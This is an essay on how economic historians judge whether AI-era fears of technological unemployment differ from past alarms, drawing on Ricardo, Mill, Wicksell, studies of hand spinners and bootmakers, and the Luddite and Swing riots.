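# How economic historians judge whether this time is different for technological unemployment

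## The 2015 paper and the debate it drew on

Technological unemployment is lack of work caused by machines replacing labour. Economists distinguish it from unemployment in a slump, when firms lay people off because customers are buying less. The fear of it goes back at least to the Industrial Revolution, the mechanisation of British industry between about 1760 and 1850. It revived in the Depression of the 1930s, and again with computers, robots and artificial intelligence. Economic historians contribute to the discussion by comparing the earlier alarms with what happened next. If those alarms proved false, that is some reason to doubt the present one, but how good a reason depends on why they proved false and whether all of them did.

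In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) used history to judge whether this time is different. Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University; Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth were then economists at Auburn University and the University of Iowa. The paper distinguishes three anxieties about technology. The first, and the only one about technological unemployment, is that machines will take over so much labour that unemployment and inequality rise, at least for a time. The second concerns technology's moral effects, which in the Industrial Revolution meant the deadening routine of the factory and today means a life without work. The third is that the great age of invention is over, whereas the first two assume that technology will keep advancing.

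### What the term covers

Keynes (1930) gave the classic definition of technological unemployment in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He described a "new disease", in which the discovery of ways to save labour was "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". As Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, Keynes distinguished this from unemployment caused by temporary economic breakdowns. Keynes called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", but he did not expect people to return to their old hours. He thought that within a hundred years they might share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and that their lasting problem would be how to use their leisure.

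People who argue about technological unemployment tend to mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether the total amount of work falls, whether particular workers lose, and how long their losses last. A machine may eliminate a trade, which is displacement, while total employment rises. The total amount of work may also fall without anyone being out of a job. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that yearly hours per worker in the industrialised West fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. They think it would be odd for economists to worry much about that decline, and are more concerned with how the remaining work is shared out. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one.

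The word "temporary" can be misleading, because a loss that lasts thirty years is short in a history covering two centuries but can last the rest of a forty-year-old's working life. The effects also differ between incumbents, who already work in a trade when the machine arrives, and entrants, the young people who would have joined it. Entrants can choose other work fairly easily, but incumbents may have to take worse work or become underemployed, meaning they have some work but less, or less regular, work than they want.

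### Suddenness

Historians call the British debate over whether machines harm workers the "machinery question". It peaked from about 1815 to 1848, but its main positions are older. Mokyr and colleagues quote Thomas Mortimer, who wrote in 1772 that he wished never to see saw mills and similar machines, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race".

Sir James Steuart (1767), in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy*, had already given a more careful answer. He thought machines could do harm by making people idle only through "the suddenness of it". Another branch of industry could take on the workers a machine displaced. He compared this to the end of a long war, when peace puts soldiers out of work. Nobody would prolong the war to keep them fed, but a statesman who failed to provide for them would be at fault. The statesman had the same duty to find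 a remedy when an industry adopted many machines at once. Steuart believed that even if the statesman neglected this duty, the inconveniences would pass and the advantage would remain.

Steuart allowed one exception, which he thought fanciful: a country with no foreign trade, no possibility of new industry, and as many people as its soil could feed, all fully employed. A worker displaced there would have no other work to move into. Steuart's optimism therefore depended on such work existing, and most of the later argument is about whether it appears and how fast.

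### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1821, David Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it, he withdrew his support for the view that workers displaced by machines would find other work, and explained how that work might fail to appear.

On that view, if machinery let the same workers make four times as many stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would want a return on it, so he would hire labour to make some other commodity. People would buy the new commodity because their desire for conveniences and ornaments has no clear limit. Workers as a class would keep their wages and enjoy cheaper goods.

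Ricardo came to think that he had confused a country's gross produce with its net produce. Gross produce is everything the country produces in a year, and net produce is what remains for profit and rent after the goods that supported the workers have been replaced. Capitalists care about net produce, but employment depends on gross produce because workers live on a stock of food and other necessities that their employers must already have. Ricardo had assumed that gross and net produce rise together, and he now constructed a case in which they do not.

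Ricardo's capitalist is a farmer who also manufactures necessaries, with a capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and implements, and £13,000 is circulating capital, which supports labour. His profit is 10 per cent, or £2,000. In an ordinary year he pays £13,000 in wages, which his workers spend on his goods, and they produce new goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of this and begins again with £13,000.

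One year he sets half his men to build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, so nobody has lost anything yet. But the men who stayed at their usual work have produced only £7,500 of food and necessaries. The machine is also worth £7,500, and with the old buildings and implements he owns £22,000, which equals his capital plus his usual profit. After he consumes his £2,000, he has £5,500 left to hire labour. That is £7,500 less than before, and the men it used to employ, nearly three-fifths of the workforce, become redundant.

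| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist starts every year with £20,000 of capital and makes the same £2,000 profit. He benefits from the machine because cheaper goods let that profit buy more. The workers bear the whole loss. Ricardo concluded that their belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed the example with modern production theory and identified two sets of assumptions under which it makes sense, so it does not hold for every machine.

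In the same chapter, Ricardo explained why he did not expect the distress to last. When goods become cheaper, a capitalist can live as well as before and save more, and those savings become capital that hires labour. The loss of gross produce happens once, but the extra savings recur every year, so they must soon outgrow it. If the machine is productive enough, the net produce alone may contain as much food as the gross did before, and then nobody need be redundant. His example also introduced the machine suddenly to make the principle clear, whereas actual inventions come gradually and mostly affect how new savings are invested, without diverting capital from wages. He did not want the state to discourage machinery either, because capital that could not earn its best return in Britain would go abroad and employ no British labour.

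His one reservation was that as a country grows richer and food becomes more expensive, wages rise and machines become more attractive, so a growing share of capital goes into them. The demand for labour still increases, but more slowly than capital does. He expected the new savings to make up for the loss "soon", but did not say how many years that would take.

In their 2015 paper, Mokyr and colleagues warn that if a man as brilliant as Ricardo could be "so terribly wrong" about machinery and the overall demand for labour, modern economists should be careful. Yet Ricardo claimed only that machinery *may* reduce the gross produce, and that workers suffer when it does. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that he thought this case restrictive. He is a poor example of a failed forecaster because he was describing a mechanism, and whether it operated in Britain has to be settled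 by evidence.

### Mill and Wicksell

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill accepted Ricardo's logic but doubted that it often described real events. In his example, a farmer spends 2,000 quarters of corn a year on labour and harvests 2,400. He then spends half his capital on a permanent improvement to the land, after which he needs half as many men. Even if the improved land yields only 1,500 quarters, he clears 500 instead of 400, but his labourers have lost half their subsistence. Mill called every attempt to prove that workers as a group cannot suffer temporarily from machinery "necessarily fallacious", including the popular reply that consumers will spend what they save on other goods. He argued that this spending creates no jobs unless somebody has the capital to produce those goods.

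In practice, though, Mill thought that improvements seldom if ever hurt the working classes as a whole, even temporarily, because they came slowly and in rich countries, where investors could pay for them out of each year's new savings. The closest he came to finding an exception in industry was the railway mania of 1845. If the companies had built every line that Parliament approved, on schedule, they would probably have drained the funds that paid wages, but they could not raise capital fast enough. He did name real cases in agriculture, in a footnote: the clearance of small farmers from the north of Scotland and the conversion of Irish land to cattle grazing after the famine.

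Mill's arithmetic also suggests what he meant by "temporary". If the farmer regularly saved his extra 100 quarters, he would replace the missing 1,000 "in a few years", or ten years without any return on the savings. Mill thought governments should help displaced workers despite the eventual benefit. Even improvements that left total employment intact would put some class of labourers out of work, and legislators could have no more legitimate concern than people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

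The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell returned to the problem in 1901 with a newer theory, in which the wage depends on what an additional worker adds to output. An invention can raise or lower that contribution. Wicksell thought Ricardo was wrong about gross produce, because free competition pushes total output towards the most that a country's resources can yield. But he thought workers could still lose through lower wages. In lines that Mokyr and colleagues quote, he wrote that the saver was the friend of labour but "the technical inventor is not infrequently its enemy". He held that great inventions had at first reduced some workers to beggary, and that further accumulation of capital would then raise wages again. On his account, machines can seriously harm workers by lowering wages while nearly everyone stays employed, so anyone who looks only at the number of people out of work could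 miss the harm.

### The dispute of the 1930s

By the end of the nineteenth century living standards were plainly rising, and most economists had dropped the subject. The Depression revived it. A witness in *Unemployment in the United States*, a record of testimony from the start of the slump, granted that technological unemployment was "no new story" but argued that the speed of recent progress had made displacement "a very different problem". According to the figures offered, output per wage earner had grown by 11 per cent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 53 per cent in the next ten. The witness was claiming, in almost those words, that this time was different, and based the claim on speed, the same variable Steuart had used. By 1935 the question had been occupying public opinion for some years, according to the preface to Woytinsky (1935), *Three Sources of Unemployment*, a study for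 the International Labour Office.

Ewan Clague, a labour economist, blamed technology for unemployment. A list of advisers published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 1931) describes him as working with an official subcommittee on technological unemployment, and he later ran the country's labour statistics for almost twenty years. Mokyr and colleagues recount that in 1935 he expected industry to keep displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them. He added that the surplus of older workers would in time be "eliminated by age and death". Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, disagreed in 1939. She argued that unemployment at the time had "little to do with machines" and that the price system was failing to let new jobs emerge.

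The two explanations are hard to tell apart during a slump, since workers are unemployed under either, but they can be tested when demand recovers. Summarising their paper in the LSE Business Review, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth observe that worries about surplus labour faded once growth returned, which favours Lonigan. This does not completely refute Clague, because he also expected the surplus to disappear, though by grimmer means. The episode still supports a point they also make about the recession of 2007–2009, that people blame machines in hard times when weak demand is the more plausible explanation.

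### The argument of 2015

Mokyr and colleagues begin with how often people have predicted widespread technological unemployment. They did so in the Industrial Revolution, in the 1930s and again in the 1990s, when the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force might be enough to produce everything needed. Mokyr and colleagues judge that such predictions were mostly wrong. But a forecast can fail several times and then come true, so the argument also needs a reason for the earlier failures.

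The paper's argument also depends on past predictions of mass unemployment having been wrong, and its evidence for this is thinner than its tone suggests. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth write that arguing machinery can cause unemployment is different from demonstrating that it did so on a large scale. That is a fair point about the burden of proof. But they also state that "the evidence is that it did not", citing an earlier book by Mokyr. Their supporting evidence is indirect. Workers' leaders complained of long hours in the mills, which would be odd if work were scarce; economists lost interest in the machinery question; and the Luddite and Swing rioters, they think, had many grievances besides machines. None of this measures unemployment, and Britain kept no regular count of the unemployed in those decades. Long hours in a Lancashire mill reveal little about a village that had lost its work,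 because different people were affected. Their wording for the LSE Business Review, "scant evidence of widespread, long-term idle labour", is easier to defend.

Their explanation of why the fears did not come true is stronger. Early machines replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not reason, read, hear or make quick decisions, so they could not do most of what people did. The machines also raised demand for labour that complemented them. Factories needed mechanics to repair the equipment, supervisors to run the shop floor and accountants to help manage enterprises larger than any that people had managed before.

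Most important, in the authors' view, inventors also created new products, which led to new occupations and whole new industries. Economists of the time almost entirely missed this. They thought about process innovation, which means finding cheaper ways to make known goods. The jobs removed by a cheaper process are easy to count, but nobody could count jobs such as telegraph operator before the telegraph existed. Mokyr and colleagues suspect that present-day forecasters make the same mistake when they ask which existing occupations a computer could do.

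Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth write that the *children* of displaced handloom weavers could work in the cotton mills, or become engineers and telegraph operators. Their example is about people entering the workforce. New work of this kind can sustain total employment, but it may do nothing for the workers who lose their jobs.

### Caveats and verdict

The three authors acknowledge this. They write that the harm to displaced people should not be trivialised. Wages eventually rose to reflect the great gains in productivity, but by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime, and they quote Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. They write more directly in the LSE Business Review that the case for pessimism about the Industrial Revolution is stronger on wages than on unemployment. Wicksell's theory allows for this harm to wages, and a worker who started in 1790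 and died in 1840 could have experienced it for an entire working life.

If early machines spared most jobs because they could not reason, read or hear, then machines that can do those things remove one of the reasons the old fears proved wrong. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledged this in 2015, writing that if artificial intelligence and robotics continue on their trend, it is "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different", with large sections of the labour market dislocated or hollowed out in the middle. They reply that people have said so before, and that new products will again create work that nobody can yet imagine. The second point assumes that a past pattern will continue. It may well be right, but by their own account nobody can name the new occupations in advance.

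They also expect that public policy will have to soften the harshest effects of this transition, although governments gave little support to people displaced by the Industrial Revolution. They see "a distinct possibility" that some classes of workers will need their wages supplemented through redistribution, and they suggest that the state may have to provide more people with basic goods such as food, housing, education and health care.

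They conclude only that the more extreme modern anxieties, long-term and ineradicable technological unemployment or a widespread loss of meaning as work changes, are "highly unlikely to come to pass". They reason that scarcity will persist and that, by the law of comparative advantage, *most* workers will still have useful tasks to perform. They do not promise that those tasks will pay a living wage, and their proposals for redistribution assume that some may not. They also do not promise that the amount of work will hold up; they expect leisure to keep growing and can imagine an economy in which only those who want to work do so. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with a prediction that AI will force a generation of existing workers out of their trades and hold down their pay for decades.

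## Hand spinners and bootmakers: counting the jobs lost and created

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth relied on indirect signs. Two historians have since tried to count the jobs that machines destroyed, each in a single trade. Benjamin Schneider studied the women who spun yarn by hand until factories took over between about 1770 and the 1830s, and found that job losses were widespread and lasting. Hillary Vipond studied English bootmakers between 1851 and 1911 and found that nearly as many jobs appeared as disappeared.

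### How many people spun

A hand spinner drew out and twisted fibres of wool, flax or cotton on a wheel, usually at home. A merchant typically supplied the fibre and paid for the yarn by the pound. Almost all spinners were women and children, who stopped spinning at harvest and resumed in winter, when farms had little work for them. One handloom weaver could need yarn from as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Spinning had spread well beyond the cloth towns, into villages where the men had quite different trades.

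Nobody counted the spinners at the time. Historians can estimate their number by dividing the fibre that Britain processed by the amount one spinner could get through, so the estimate depends heavily on how fast she worked. Many writers, then and since, have assumed that she spun about a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), checked this against the account books of workhouses, charities, a spinning school and a cloth merchant. Spinners in a workhouse at Ely, who made very fine yarn, averaged 1.12 pounds of wool a week. The merchant's spinners, at Sudbury, averaged 3.36 pounds. One of them, a Widow Watson, returned 63 pounds in 32 weeks. At these speeds, the same quantity of cloth required far more spinners than the pound-a-day rule implies.

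The account books are also evidence on whether spinning was a regular job or a way to fill spare time. Sir Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor in the 1790s, wrote that a single woman could spin six pounds a week and a married woman only two and a half, which would mean that most wives spun part-time. The gap in the accounts was perhaps 25 per cent at most. But Humphries and Schneider chose records of people who seemed to work steadily, so their sample is a weak guide to how many others spun only now and then.

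Estimates of the number of hand spinners still vary widely. Craig Muldrew, the historian who revived interest in the subject, estimated more than a million women and children by 1750. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, thought Britain may have needed more than 500,000 if all worked full time. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, which summarises his 2026 study in *Past & Present*, gives about 700,000 around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. On Schneider's figure or Muldrew's, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside agriculture.

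### What the mills replaced

Manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning first, because it was the easiest, and wool and flax later. Workers turned the earliest machines by hand. Water wheels came into use from about 1770, and steam engines after that. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Schneider infers that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find other work.

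That figure compares shares of a population that more than doubled between 1770 and 1851, and few of the spinners of 1770 were still alive in 1851, so it is not a count of women dismissed. It measures how much employment the rest of the economy had to replace, but doesn't show how much it did replace. Cheap yarn made more work for handloom weavers, but they were mostly men in the textile districts of the North.

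Schneider had no unemployment rate to show whether other work for women appeared, so he collected statements from more than 200 written sources about whether particular places had work for women, and what kind. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew on more than 2,200 separate observations.

The most important sources are three surveys. Arthur Young, a writer on agriculture, made three tours of England around 1770 and published what he and his correspondents saw. Women could find work almost everywhere, and more than half of the places he described in enough detail had spinning. Eden's survey, published in 1797, covered fewer places, and only a handful of them had little or only seasonal work for women. In the 1830s the royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, sent questions to parishes across the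 country. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent said the work was seasonal, including some that had also called it scarce or irregular. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

Young may have visited more prosperous places than the ones that answered the commission, so Schneider matched the locations that appear in both surveys. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 per cent had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work, and more than 20 per cent had seasonal work.

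### How far the evidence goes

Matching parishes accounts for differences between places, but not for other changes over the sixty years. Humphries and Schneider point out that arable farms needed less labour in the same period, which must account for some of the shortage in the 1830s. Farming is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because respondents in some parishes named spinning unprompted and other witnesses blamed the machines directly. But nobody has worked out how much of the shortage each cause produced.

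The evidence also mixes unemployment with underemployment. A woman who made hay in July and spun in January kept her July work when hand spinning disappeared, but had none in January. A modern survey would classify her differently depending on the month. Schneider argues that technological unemployment takes this form when few women have a single occupation or employer. That is reasonable, but it means his percentages describe parishes with too little work, and nobody can convert them into a number of people out of work.

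Some scholars doubt that women lost their work, and argue that they gave it up because they preferred housework or leisure. In their view, families chose to rely on a male breadwinner as they grew richer. Humphries and Schneider object that the timing is wrong. Families came to depend on men's wages before those wages were high enough to support them, and often ended up on parish relief. One would not expect this if they were choosing more comfort at home. Parishes also complained of too little work rather than too few willing women, although the commission questioned the parishes and not the women themselves. Choice may explain more of the change later in the century, when men earned more.

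Historians also dispute how much the families lost, though this does not much affect the count of jobs. Muldrew thought spinning often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that spinners earned enough to make it worth inventing machines to replace them. Humphries and Schneider found that wages were low and did not rise before mechanisation. In *Losing the thread* (2020), they defended their wage series against Allen's criticism. If they are right, each spinner lost less than Allen's figures suggest, but the families were poorer and had less to fall back on.

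Schneider calls the case atypical because spinning employed so large a share of the workforce and productivity rose so much. He reports that, in ongoing research, he and Jonathan Jayes have found other notable examples of machines replacing workers, some of which led to long-term unemployment. The parish evidence has gaps but is too consistent to dismiss, and one case this large is enough to contradict the 2015 paper's denial of large-scale unemployment. It does not show how often machines have this effect.

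### Why historians overlooked the spinners

Most histories of technology and work leave out the spinners, partly because women left fewer records than men. Women combined several kinds of work and seldom had an occupational title, so historians could mistake the loss of their spinning work for a minor episode. Schneider adds that the belief that women had stopped working voluntarily gave scholars a reason not to look for unemployment. Quantitative historians also had no data series to analyse, and probably did not consider analysing written descriptions systematically.

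Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, trace the neglect through a century of debate about living standards. In 1926, J. H. Clapham acknowledged that some regions had lost their spinning, but claimed without evidence that other rural work had replaced it and that only "some widows and others who had lived by spinning" suffered severely. Later writers acknowledged pockets of underemployment, or discussed mainly men's unemployment. Historians of women's work, beginning with Ivy Pinchbeck in 1930, were the main dissenters, but they did not measure the loss systematically.

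### Bootmaking

Vipond had much better records, because bootmaking mechanised after Britain had begun to take detailed censuses. England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to an account of her research in the newsletter Platypus Economics. They cut, stitched and finished boots by hand. Organised workers kept the sewing machine out of the English trade in 1855, but employers had brought it in by 1858 (Vipond 2020, *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*). Workers using the new technology could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods. Faster stitching also put pressure on employers to speed up every other step. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for more than a year to stop it.

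This upheaval barely shows in the industry's total employment, which was still about 213,000 in 1911. Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, explains how she broke this total down. Householders had described each person's occupation in their own words, and census clerks sorted the hundreds of thousands of different descriptions into about 800 industries, which most researchers have used ever since. A cordwainer (a traditional shoemaker), a binder and a riveter all received the same code, for bootmaker. A modern digitisation project kept the original wording, however, and Vipond used it to divide the industries into about 15,000 narrower categories, which she calls tasks.

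Binders, for example, sewed together the upper part of the boot by hand, while sewing machinists did the same work with a machine. If a hundred machinists replaced a hundred binders, total employment in the industry would not change, but Vipond's data would show a hundred jobs lost and a hundred created.

She built these categories from more than 170 million individual records in the censuses of 1851 to 1911. In bootmaking, she found that 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. About two-thirds of the old craft jobs disappeared. The new jobs included machinists, riveters and machine operators, as well as the foremen, clerks and wholesalers that a factory industry needed.

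Existing bootmakers rarely lost their trade, which shrank because young men stopped entering it. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The loss of 152,000 jobs over sixty years averages about 2,500 a year, or a little over 1 per cent of the 1851 workforce. If bootmakers worked for forty years, about 2.5 per cent would leave each year through age or death. The craft could therefore shrink as fast as it did without anyone losing his job, provided few recruits replaced the men who left.

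The evidence is less reassuring for women. The number of binders, who were mostly women, fell steeply after 1858, and nearly every county lost 90 per cent of them. In her preliminary results of 2020, Vipond estimated that about 30,000 women had experienced technological unemployment and that machines had displaced 110,000 men. Her later finding about incumbents changes the conclusion for men, but the explanation for it, that young men stayed out of the trade, does not account for the decline in binders.

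Census job titles also don't show earnings or hours. A man who called himself a cordwainer in 1881 might have had plenty of orders or only a few repairs a week. Vipond's evidence can therefore miss underemployment, which Schneider's parish reports were well suited to recording, and some of the contrast between the two trades may come from this difference in sources.

### Why the outcomes differed

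The number of jobs in a trade equals its output divided by output per worker. When each bootmaker could make four times as many boots, the trade had to sell about four times as many to keep the same number of jobs. Boots became cheaper, and sales rose almost enough to do this. Yarn sales would have had to grow a hundredfold to preserve the jobs in spinning, but Humphries and Schneider find that demand rose only to a limited extent in the short run.

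Vipond told Platypus Economics that she thinks the slow pace of change did much to protect older bootmakers. But speed explains less of the difference between bootmakers and spinners than one might expect. Even if all 700,000 spinning jobs disappeared between 1770 and 1830, the average loss was about 1.7 per cent a year, still below the rate at which people leave a trade through age and death. Local losses were sometimes sharper, since a village could lose its spinning as soon as the merchant stopped sending fibre. But gradual change can also spare existing workers and still leave the next generation worse off. Many of the women who were short of work in the 1830s were too young to have spun before the machines came, and their villages had no other work to replace spinning.

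In both trades the new jobs were in different places from the old. Nearly half of the new bootmaking jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, while craft jobs disappeared almost everywhere. The first spinning mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote areas, and steam later drew the industry into northern towns. Many rural districts that had depended on spinning lost their industry.

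A spinner's family could seldom follow the work. Early mill owners wanted women and children but had few jobs for men, so a farm labourer who moved for his wife's job might find no work himself. Many owners instead took on workhouse orphans, who had no families to move. In bootmaking the sewing machinists were mostly women, so being a woman did not exclude a binder, but she would usually have had to move to one of two counties. Schneider and Vipond conclude more generally that age, gender, education and location limited who could take the jobs that machines created. Young men had the best chance of adapting, because they could choose a different trade before they had spent years learning the old one. The bootmaking figures do not include the pay of those who chose a trade outside the industry.

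## Luddites, handloom weavers and farm labourers: protest and falling pay

Between 1811 and 1832 English workers smashed stocking frames, shearing frames, power looms and threshing machines. If they did this to defend their jobs, they presumably believed machines were putting them out of work. Mokyr and colleagues think this motive has been "greatly exaggerated". They compare the riots to the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests because both had many causes and rather unclear goals. The rioters' motives don't establish whether machines put them out of work, since workers could be wrong to fear a machine, or could riot over pay and later lose their living to one.

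### The Luddites

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Their movement began in the Nottinghamshire hosiery trade in 1811 and spread the next year to the woollen district of Yorkshire and the cotton towns of Lancashire and Cheshire. Isolated attacks continued until 1816. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* (2025), the historical geographer Carl Griffin reviews a century of research on the Luddites and finds that their grievances differed by region.

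Nottinghamshire knitters objected to low piece rates, to employers who hired workers without an apprenticeship, and to payment in goods instead of cash. They did not object to knitting frames in general, which they had worked on for generations. Early in 1811, at the village of Arnold, they took a working part out of the frames and left it in local churches as security for the employers' good behaviour. When that failed, they started breaking frames in March. In November, attackers at Bulwell destroyed one hosier's wide frames and left his standard frames untouched. Employers used the wide frames to make cheaper, poorer stockings, and to replace men with women at lower pay. The knitters were protesting about wages and working practices, as the 2015 paper claims, but one of those practices was the use of a new machine to undercut them.

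In Yorkshire the protesters were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by shearing its surface by hand. The shearing frame did the same work mechanically. Croppers began destroying the frames near Huddersfield in February 1812, and in late March the attacks spread to Leeds. Within a fortnight, the Luddites had wrecked most of the frames that were not in the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. They then attacked the large mills. After soldiers killed two of them at one mill, they murdered the owner of another. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth accept that these men clearly meant to slow mechanisation.

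Motives in Lancashire are harder to separate because attacks on power looms there overlapped with food riots and radical politics. In April 1812, food rioters from Macclesfield went on to a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke its looms. Mokyr and colleagues read the Lancashire attacks as a dispute between employers and workers in which machines were a convenient target.

### Machine-breaking as bargaining

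This reading goes back to *The machine breakers* by the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), which described much of the wrecking as "collective bargaining by riot". Weavers and miners had used this tactic throughout the eighteenth century, often against equipment that replaced nobody. It suited workers who were scattered across villages and had no strike fund. An employer could replace workers who stopped work, but the replacements couldn't use broken frames. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that knitters were on strike against a firm whose men mostly owned their own frames. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters, and he thought destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective method against those firms.

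Hobsbawm's essay gives less support to the 2015 paper than this suggests. He also described a second sort of wrecking, aimed at labour-saving machines, and thought the hostility behind it was well founded. In his view, workers wanted to avoid unemployment and keep their customary standard of living, and whether they attacked a machine depended on what threatened these at the time. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against new looms in 1675, printed cottons in 1719, immigrants working below the usual rate in 1736 and wage cuts in the 1760s. If he is right, a grievance about pay is not evidence that workers had no grievance about machines.

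He also explained why workers seldom resisted new machines on a large scale. Employers tended to install them when trade was good and displaced workers could find other work. By the time a slump came, the machines were running and new workers had learned to operate them. Griffin finds that the main waves of machine-breaking coincided with depressions, and that rioters often attacked machines that had been in use for years. In April 1826, after a financial crisis, crowds in Lancashire destroyed about 1,000 power looms in three days. The rarity of riots against new machines is therefore weak evidence that the machines did little harm. The timing also means that a riot against a machine may have been caused as much by a slump in demand as by the machine itself.

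Handloom weavers and frame knitters had good reason to be pessimistic about their own prospects, including those whose immediate quarrel was over piece rates. Mokyr and colleagues report that factories "quite rapidly wiped out" both groups after 1815, and that the real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. They also write that the Luddites' fear of machinery impoverishing workers was "not realized". These statements can both be true if the second is about workers in general.

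### The Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest came from farm labourers. Their riots, named after the fictitious "Captain Swing" whose signature appeared on threatening letters, began in Kent in August 1830. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties by 1832, including arson, attacks on officials and the destruction of threshing machines. The authorities executed 19 people and sent 505 to Australia as convicts.

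Threshing separates grain from husks. Labourers did it by hand in winter, beating the crop with a flail, and it could provide up to half of their income that season. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one tenfold. Farmers often gave the remaining work to women and boys.

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth argue that the riots were aimed as much at cheap Irish migrant labour as at the machines. Caprettini and Voth tested the importance of the machines directly in *Rage against the Machines* (2020). They searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, some offering a farm for sale or lease with its machine and others placed by manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture and compared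 the result with a list of riots in 9,674 parishes.

Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of parishes with at least one. After allowing for population density, the share of farm workers and distance from the first riots, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This correlation could understate the effect of the machines on rioting if farmers avoided buying them where they feared a riot, or overstate it if something else about a parish encouraged both machines and riots. The newspaper record is also very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements for one in only 36 of those. Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects how many machines a parish has but has no other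 connection with rioting, so if riots vary with it, the machines must be the reason.

The study used heavy clay soil as an instrument for the adoption of threshing machines. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and wheat was harder to grow on most British clay, so farmers on heavy soil had less use for a machine. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. The heavy-soil parishes had seen no less unrest than others before 1830, and they were similar in population density, occupations and spending on poor relief.

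By this method, each additional machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, more than sixteen times the estimate from the simple correlation. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to the biases they were trying to remove. But the figure is too large to take literally, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Multiplying the figure by the number of machines they recorded gives about 0.4 riots per parish, which is more than took place. The margin of error includes values half as large, and each recorded machine must represent several that nobody advertised.

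The effect also depended on what else labourers could do. Caprettini and Voth found that in the half of parishes closest to any of 15 manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half, presumably because labourers who lost threshing work could leave for a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Families without access to this land depended more on winter wages. The instrument was too weak to use on these smaller groups of parishes, so both results are correlations, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

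The study is strong evidence that threshing machines helped cause the Swing riots, and it makes the word "exaggerated" hard to defend in that case. It doesn't settle how much Irish labour mattered, because Caprettini and Voth had too little data to include either that or discontent with the Poor Law. If Irish migrants looked for work mainly in wheat districts, the machines' estimated effect, which relies on soil as an instrument, could include some of the migrants' influence.

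Soil also cannot explain why the riots came in 1830, when some districts had already used threshing machines for decades. Griffin emphasises that the first machine-breakers were sentenced to only four days in gaol, which encouraged others. Caprettini and Voth mention bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium. The rioters also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, and in the forested parts of Hampshire, where there were few machines, they pulled down workhouses.

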